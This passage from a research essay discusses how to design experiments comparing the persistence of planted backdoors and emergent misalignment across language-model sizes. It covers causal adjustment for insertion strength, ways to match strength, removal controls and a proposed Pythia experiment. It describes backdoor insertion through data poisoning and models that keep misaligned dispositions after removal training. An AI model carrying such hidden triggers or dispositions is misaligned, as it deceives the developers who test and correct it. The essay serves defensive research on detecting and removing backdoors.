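The choice of scale also mattered in Liu and colleagues' study. One control experiment replaced training on the contradictory answers with training on an unrelated task, emotion recognition. The text route still lost significantly more when the loss was measured by the similarity of the answers, but not when it was measured by the log-probability of the correct answer. The result of a comparison between model sizes could also depend on the scale, which is a reason to report it on more than one.

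Measurement error also tends to make the gain and the loss rise together, even if learning more has no effect on forgetting. Both include the score after learning, so if chance raises that score by 0.1 on some item, it raises both by 0.1. An experimenter can avoid this by measuring the score after learning twice, on separate samples of answers, and using one measurement for the gain and the other for the loss.

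The adjustment also requires that nothing else affects both the backdoor's starting strength and how much of it is lost. If the larger model had a higher learning rate during insertion, for instance, the backdoor might be both stronger and stored in a way that later training disturbs less. Adjusting for strength would remove only the first effect, and the second would look like an effect of size.

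Finally, the comparison needs a range of starting strengths at each size. Under halving, the small model loses 3.5 points of log-odds and the large model loses 7. Each model may have lost seven eighths of its starting strength, or the large model may have lost 3.5 points more because of its size. With one model of each size, no calculation can distinguish these explanations. Liu and colleagues could separate gain from route because each of their 500 test items had its own gain. Measuring strength on many prompts would help in the same way, but with one insertion run per size, we still wouldn't know whether another model of that size would behave similarly.

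## When and how to equalise insertion strength before comparing sizes

Equalising insertion strength is appropriate only for estimating the direct effect of size, not the total effect, so the experimenter needs to decide before training which effect to estimate.

### Which question calls for equal strength

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* studies a threat where the total effect matters. An attacker who puts poisoned documents on the web cannot adjust the dose to the size of the model trained on them. If larger models learn the backdoor more firmly, that is part of the danger to their developers. Developers would not notice the backdoor from ordinary testing, because the poison did not lower the models' scores on capability benchmarks.

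Adjusting for strength here could make a real risk disappear. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper on software for causal analysis, describes a data scientist who adjusts for a variable in the belief that it is a confounder and gets a precise estimate of zero. The variable is in fact a mediator, and the true total effect is 10. More data would not reveal the mistake, since the estimate is already precise. *EIC (Expert Information Criterion) not AIC* (2020), a guide for biologists, likewise advises against adjusting for mediators when estimating a total effect, because doing so pulls the estimate towards zero. (The smoking example from Smit and colleagues showed that the error can also go the other way.)

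Experimenters can also make this adjustment by accident. *Regression and Causality* (2020) extends the warning to any variable that a mediator influences. The behaviour rate before removal is such a variable, because it depends on insertion strength. An experimenter who keeps only models with a starting rate above 90% has therefore partly adjusted for strength, and may underestimate what the same data does to models of different sizes.

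The direct effect matters when a developer has removed a backdoor from a small research model and wants to know whether the method will work on a model ten times as large. If the larger model acquired its backdoor from other data, comparing models trained on equal doses of the research data is of little use. The developer needs to know how the effort required for removal depends on model size when backdoor strength is held fixed.

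#### Does equalising throw away something real?

One objection to equalising is that a small model with an artificially strengthened backdoor has little relevance outside the laboratory. If larger models learn the same data more firmly, that is an effect of scale, and equalising removes it from the comparison.

This is a good reason not to report the direct effect alone, but an experimenter can report both. Suppose that identical data leaves a small model with log-odds of 4 and a large one with 8, and that 1,000 removal examples take 2 points from the small model and 1.6 from the large one. The number of examples needed to bring the behaviour rate down to 5% is then:

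| Starting log-odds | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,470 | 4,340 |
| 8 | 5,470 | 6,840 |

The total effect is 3,370 examples, the difference between the small model at a strength of 4 and the large model at a strength of 8. At a strength of 4, slower removal accounts for 870 of these and the large model's stronger start for 2,500. At a strength of 8, slower removal accounts for 1,370 and the stronger start for 2,000. Because the split depends on the chosen strength, a report should give all four numbers where possible.

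### How holding strength fixed can introduce bias

Comparing only models that happen to be equally strong can create a difference that size did not cause. Suppose good pretraining makes a model learn everything better, including the planted behaviour and its correction. Suppose also that large size and good pretraining each add 4 points of log-odds, but only pretraining affects the speed of removal.

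| Model | Pretraining | Log-odds after the same insertion data | Log-odds lost per 1,000 removal examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Poor | 4 | 2 |
| Small | Good | 8 | 3 |
| Large | Poor | 8 | 2 |
| Large | Good | 12 | 3 |

At an insertion strength of 8, the large model loses its backdoor a third more slowly than the small one. Pretraining causes this difference, because a small model reaches 8 only if it was pretrained well and a large model only if it was pretrained poorly.

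*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, calls this *explaining away*. Its example is a hospital that admits people with either of two unrelated diseases. Among its patients, having one disease makes the other less likely, because either one is enough to explain the admission. A variable with two causes, such as admission, is a *collider*. Insertion strength is also a collider if size and pretraining both affect it.

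The bias can reverse the sign of an effect. *Can collider bias fully explain the obesity paradox?* (2016) considers comparisons between obese and non-obese people who all have diabetes, which obesity can cause. It gives numerical examples in which obesity looks protective in this comparison although its direct effect is harmful.

#### Setting strength instead of selecting for it

The bias in the table comes from leaving out two of the four models. If the experimenter instead adjusts the insertion data until all four reach 8, each size has one model that loses 2 points per 1,000 examples and one that loses 3, so the average loss is the same for both sizes and the false effect of size disappears.

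Researchers can assign the insertion dose at random in a persistence experiment, which is an advantage over most research on mediators. Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, note that researchers can often randomise an exposure but not the mediator. They therefore calculate how far hidden common causes of the mediator and the outcome could shift the direct and indirect effects. Randomising the insertion dose comes close to randomising strength, but the dose may also affect removal in other ways, for instance by changing how broadly the model has learned the behaviour.

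Most model families also have only one model of each size, so pretraining differences cannot average out. *Bias and sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounders in linear structural equation models* (2021) works out which estimates a hidden variable distorts, depending on what it is linked to. Its results translate to persistence experiments roughly as follows:

| Hidden difference | Example | Total effect | Direct effect | Part due to strength |
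|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to size and strength | A lower insertion learning rate for larger models | Biased | Unbiased | Biased |
| Linked to size and removal | A lower removal learning rate for larger models | Biased | Biased | Unbiased |
| Linked to strength and removal | Pretraining quality, if unrelated to size | Unbiased | Biased | Biased |

If pretraining quality also varies with size, it distorts the total effect as well. Canale points out that the Qwen2.5 models differ in architecture and pretraining settings, so a trend across them is not an effect of size alone. He recommends families such as Pythia, whose developers trained models from 70M to 12B parameters on the same text in the same order.

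### Ways to reach a common strength

After choosing one of the likelihood measures described earlier, an experimenter can use several methods to make every model start removal at the same value, but each method leaves something else unequal.

| Method | What stays unequal between sizes |
|---|---|
| Stop insertion when each model reaches the chosen strength | Training steps, examples seen, distance the weights moved |
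| Give each size a different number of insertion examples | Variety of examples, share of clean data or number of steps |
| Insert strongly everywhere, then scale the weight changes back | Fraction of the trained change that remains |
| Insert at several doses per size and compare whole curves | The dose behind any given strength |

#### Stopping early

The simplest method is to measure log-odds every few training steps and stop training each model when it first reaches a set value, say 6. If the large model takes 200 steps and the small one takes 800, the small one will have trained on four times as many examples.

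A learning rate that falls during training can spoil the match, because the model that stops early does so at a higher rate and its last steps have been larger. A constant rate avoids this. Noise can also spoil the match, because a model's measured score can rise above 6 before its true strength does. The experimenter should therefore measure each saved model again on fresh prompts and use that second score.

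#### Changing the dose

Another option is to give the larger model fewer insertion examples and let both models finish training, though the difference may have to be very large. In the simple model of learning described earlier, log-odds near certainty rise with the logarithm of the number of examples. Closing a gap of 4 points in log-odds then requires a 55-fold difference in the number of examples, so if the small model had 5,000, the large one would get about 90. That may be too few to teach the behaviour across many subjects, in which case the models would match on the tested prompts but the larger one would show the behaviour on a narrower range of subjects.

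Adding clean examples to the large model's training equalises the number of steps but changes the proportion of clean data, and the password experiment suggested that this proportion can itself affect persistence. Giving both models the same 90 prompts, repeated more often for the small model, equalises prompt variety, but the small model may then memorise the prompts.

For dispositions, the dose is also worth counting in tokens. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained a 14B model on bad advice from several subjects. Code answers averaged 108 tokens and finance answers only 44, so equal numbers of examples would have given the model far more text about code. Nadaf instead gave each training run a budget of 230,447 answer tokens.

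#### Scaling the weight changes back

Wang and colleagues describe a way of weakening a planted behaviour after training, which they use to preserve a model's general abilities:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained

At q = 1 the model keeps the whole trained change, and at q = 0 it returns to the original. With LoRA, applying q only requires multiplying one scaling setting by it. An experimenter could train every size on the same data and then lower q in the larger models until the insertion strengths match.

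This method keeps examples, steps and schedule equal, but a model trained strongly and then scaled back may not resemble one trained for less time. It keeps the pattern of a long training run at reduced magnitude, and might lose the behaviour more or less easily as a result. Before relying on this method, an experimenter should check, at one model size, that the behaviour is about equally hard to remove from both kinds of model.

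#### Several doses at every size

The most informative method is to insert the behaviour at several doses in each model size, measure its strength in every model, and plot removal effort against strength. The ranges of strength need to overlap across sizes, but no two models have to match exactly. The plot also shows how removal effort rises with strength within each size, which a single matched pair cannot show.

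Within a single model size, a model with stronger insertion has also been trained on more examples. If the insertion becomes harder to remove as its strength rises, either the strength or something else about the extra examples could be responsible. A useful check is to reach the same strength in two ways at one size, with many different examples or with fewer examples repeated, and see whether the two insertions are equally hard to remove.

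#### Equal likelihood, unequal sharpness

None of these methods controls how well a backdoor tolerates changes to the weights. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) produced language models with the same minimal pretraining loss by training for longer after the loss had settled, making the model larger, or changing the training algorithm. Models in flatter regions of low loss still did better on later tasks.

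They studied pretraining on simplified data, not backdoors, but two of their three ways of varying flatness also apply when comparing model sizes. A small model may need longer training to match a large one, and the two differ in size by design. Either difference could leave the models with equal likelihood but unequal flatness. In the small models that Zhao and colleagues studied, backdoors in broader regions lasted longer, so a difference in flatness could easily be mistaken for an effect of size or hide one.

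One test that takes little compute is to add random noise to each model's weights, scaled to the magnitude of those weights, and measure how far the backdoor's log-odds fall. If they fall much further in one model, the backdoors were not inserted equally strongly, even though their log-odds were equal before the noise. Random noise is only a rough guide, because removal training moves the weights in particular directions.

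### Checking that two models match

Nadaf's study gives an example of checking a match in likelihood units. It concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Nadaf used the published recipe to retrain three published models of this kind, all based on Qwen2.5 14B, and compared the copies with the originals. The score was how much the average log-probability of misaligned answers rose relative to the untouched model, measured in *nats* (natural-log units). One nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

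| Training subject | Published model | Retrained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 119.9 | 120.8 | 0.9 |
| Financial advice | 119.5 | 120.3 | 0.8 |
| Extreme sports | 117.9 | 117.7 | −0.2 |

All three copies came within a nat of their originals. This is a far stricter check than finding that a copy and its original behave badly at similar rates, but a close score does not show that two models learned the same thing. The published medical model is closer to the published financial model (0.4 nats) than to its own copy (0.9 nats), even though the two published models were trained on different advice.

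Most of the rise may also have little to do with misalignment. In another part of the study, Nadaf trained models on mixtures of four subjects. Bad advice raised the score by 128.2 nats and harmless data raised it by 115.2, so only about 13 nats were specific to the bad advice. If the same holds for the three models in the table, a difference of 0.9 nats is about 7% of the rise specific to bad advice, compared with under 1% of the total rise. Experimenters should therefore match sizes on the rise over a control trained on harmless data, and repeat the match on more than one kind of prompt. Nadaf's models were all the same size, so the study does not show how hard it would be to match models of different sizes this way.

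How closely insertion strengths need to match depends on the size of the effect the experimenter hopes to detect. If removal lowers log-odds by 2 points per 1,000 examples, a mismatch of half a point changes the number of examples needed for removal by 250. That matters little when looking for a difference of 3,000 examples, but it could hide or produce most of a difference of 300.

### A proposed experiment with 72 removal runs

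The following design is a proposal, and no one has reported running it. It uses the phrase backdoor in three Pythia models, with 410M, 2.8B and 12B parameters.

1. Insert the backdoor at four doses: 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 triggered examples.
2. Repeat each insertion with three random seeds, which change the order of the data. Three sizes, four doses and three seeds give 36 inserted models.
3. Measure each model's strength on fresh prompts, against clean controls of the same size.
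4. Train one copy of each model on ordinary text without the trigger, and another on text in which the trigger precedes a normal continuation. These two removal methods give 72 runs.
5. Record the number of examples after which the behaviour rate is below 5% and stays there at the next check.

Using the same four doses at every size lets the experimenter estimate two effects from the same runs: the total effect, by comparing models at equal doses, and the direct effect, by comparing them at equal strengths. By the logarithmic rule, a 64-fold range of doses spreads strength over about 4.2 points within each size. If a pilot shows that strength at equal doses differs by nearly that much between sizes, the ranges of strength will hardly overlap, and the smaller models will also need some larger doses.

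#### Reading the plot

The experimenter then plots removal cost against starting strength, with one line for each size. A simple equation for the lines is:

cost = a + b × strength + c × log N + d × strength × log N

N is the number of weights. The table gives invented costs for a small model and four possible large ones, with removal speeds similar to those in the earlier examples.

| Starting log-odds | Small model | Large: shared line | Large: parallel line | Large: half the speed | Large: crossing line |
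|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 3,500 |
| 7 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 5,500 |
| 9 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 12,000 | 7,500 |

- **A shared line** (c and d are zero) means that strength explains the trend. Larger models may still cost more to correct at equal doses, but only because they sit further along the line.
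- **Parallel lines** (only d is zero) mean a direct effect of the same amount at every strength, such as a delay of 1,000 examples before removal begins to work.
- **Crossing lines** mean an interaction. In the last column, the large model is easier to correct when the backdoor is weak and harder when it is strong, so no single number describes the effect of size.

In the column for half the speed, the large model's cost is twice the small model's at every strength. The gap between their lines therefore widens as strength rises, so the equation gives a nonzero d, which suggests an interaction. On a logarithmic scale of cost, however, the two lines are parallel. The experimenter should look at both scales before concluding that the effect of size depends on strength.

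A shared line also needs positive evidence, because noisy data can make different lines look the same. Before the runs begin, the experimenter should state the smallest direct effect that would matter, say a 25% difference in cost, and claim a shared line only if the confidence interval excludes anything larger. Canale uses a margin in a similar way to decide whether a cost grows as fast as model size.

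#### What three sizes can and cannot show

The 72 runs are not independent, because each inserted model goes through both removal methods, and they cover only three model sizes. The design can show whether these three models fall on the same line, but it is poorly suited to estimating how persistence varies with model size in general.

Canale gives a formula for the precision of a fitted power law. With five sizes spread over a 100-fold range, the 95% interval extends 0.87σ either side of the exponent, where σ is the scatter in the logarithm of cost between sizes. With three sizes over this design's 29-fold range, it extends 5.3σ. If σ is 0.3, these intervals are about ±0.26 and ±1.6, and the wider one rules out almost no exponents of interest. If there is money for more runs, adding two sizes would be better than adding more seeds. Five sizes would need 60 inserted models and 120 removal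 runs.

Seeds still matter because the amount of training a model needs can vary widely from one run to the next, as it did for Canale's 72B model. His 67 main runs took 68 hours of GPU time, and the whole project cost about $360. He trained only small adapters, so full fine-tuning would cost more.

Some runs will probably never reach the target. They should stay in the analysis, because dropping them would remove the most persistent backdoors from the comparison. Canale's method treats the amount of removal training needed as above the last amount tested for these runs, and as between two checkpoints for successful runs. This works only if enough runs succeed, and too few did in Canale's blind removal. A pilot should therefore confirm that each removal method works on at least some models of every size. If it does not, the fall in log-odds after a fixed number of examples is a better outcome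 to compare.

### Controls during removal

Even if the models have equal insertion strength, the comparison is unfair when removal training differs between sizes. The same four problems arise however the experimenter matched the models.

#### A learning rate suited to each size

A single learning rate may suit some model sizes better than others, and in the Qwen2.5 sweep a change of rate was enough to erase a trend. Researchers can instead tune the rate for each size, using spare models excluded from the results. Each size should get the same number of trials and the same goal, such as the lowest removal cost that keeps capability loss within the limit. Also reporting results at one common rate would show how much they depend on the tuning.

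Tuning the rate is different from letting the whole training recipe vary with model size. Canale reanalysed public data on Pythia text classifiers that Howe and colleagues had trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to cause mistakes. The attacks grew stronger over the course of training, which lasted 60 rounds for the smallest model and 5 for the largest. The small models therefore faced a more gradual increase in difficulty, which probably inflated their costs. The four smallest models shared a recipe, but the interval for their exponent, −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show how much the differences in recipe mattered.

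#### Examples and compute

The same reanalysis shows why training effort should be measured in both examples and compute. As model size N increased, the number of training examples needed to resist the attacks fell as N^−0.42, but the compute rose as N^0.60, so resistance became easier to train by the first measure and harder by the second.

For ordinary removal training, compute is roughly 6 × N × the number of training tokens. Examples are the better unit for studying how quickly models learn a correction, or for a defender who has few of them, while compute is better for budgeting. A developer may also care about removal compute as a share of pretraining compute, which fell in the classifier data from about 0.3% at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest.

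Neither unit includes evaluation, which took 45% to 71% of GPU time for models of 3B and above in Canale's experiments. Both also leave out the work of finding the behaviour, which may be the hardest part for a defender who does not know the trigger.

#### A limit on lost capability

A limit on capability loss, such as Canale's limit of 2 points on a knowledge test, is necessary but can itself create a trend with model size. Canale's smallest Qwen2.5 model lost capability while training corrected its false answers and risky dispositions, and it met the target in only one of six runs. The larger models stayed within the limit, so they looked easier to correct partly because they lost less capability.

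The effect was clearer in the Qwen3 family. For risky dispositions, Canale estimated a compute exponent of 0.30 and concluded that the compute needed grew more slowly than model size. Without the capability limit, the estimate rose to 0.59 and the conclusion no longer held. Leaving out the smallest model raised it to 0.85. Reporting compute both with and without the limit is safer, as is checking whether one fragile model produces the trend.

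#### Whether the behaviour returns

A model that meets the target may only have suppressed the behaviour, and larger models might suppress more and forget less, or the reverse. The simplest check is to continue with training unrelated to the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning on ordinary software tasks after fine-tuning had weakened a backdoor in a 7B model. Over 150 steps, the behaviour rate rose from 51% to 70% when the trigger was at the first possible position, but only from 41% to 44% when it was at a random position. A test with the trigger in only one position could therefore miss most of the behaviour's return.

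Another check is to retrain each model on a few of the original insertion examples and count how many it takes to bring the behaviour back. A model that still holds part of the backdoor should need fewer than a clean model of the same size. The clean model is essential because a larger model may learn the phrase faster even without earlier training on it.

Nadaf used a more direct test for a disposition. He edited a model's weights to block a set of internal directions associated with misalignment, then added those directions back into its internal activity in increasing amounts. If the edit had removed the disposition, bringing it back should have required a larger amount. The likelihood of misaligned answers began to rise at the same amount as in the unedited model, so Nadaf concluded that the edit had left the disposition in place. He tested only a weight edit, but the same test could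 apply to removal training. A comparison between sizes should use the change in the required amount within each model, since the scale of internal activity can differ between sizes.
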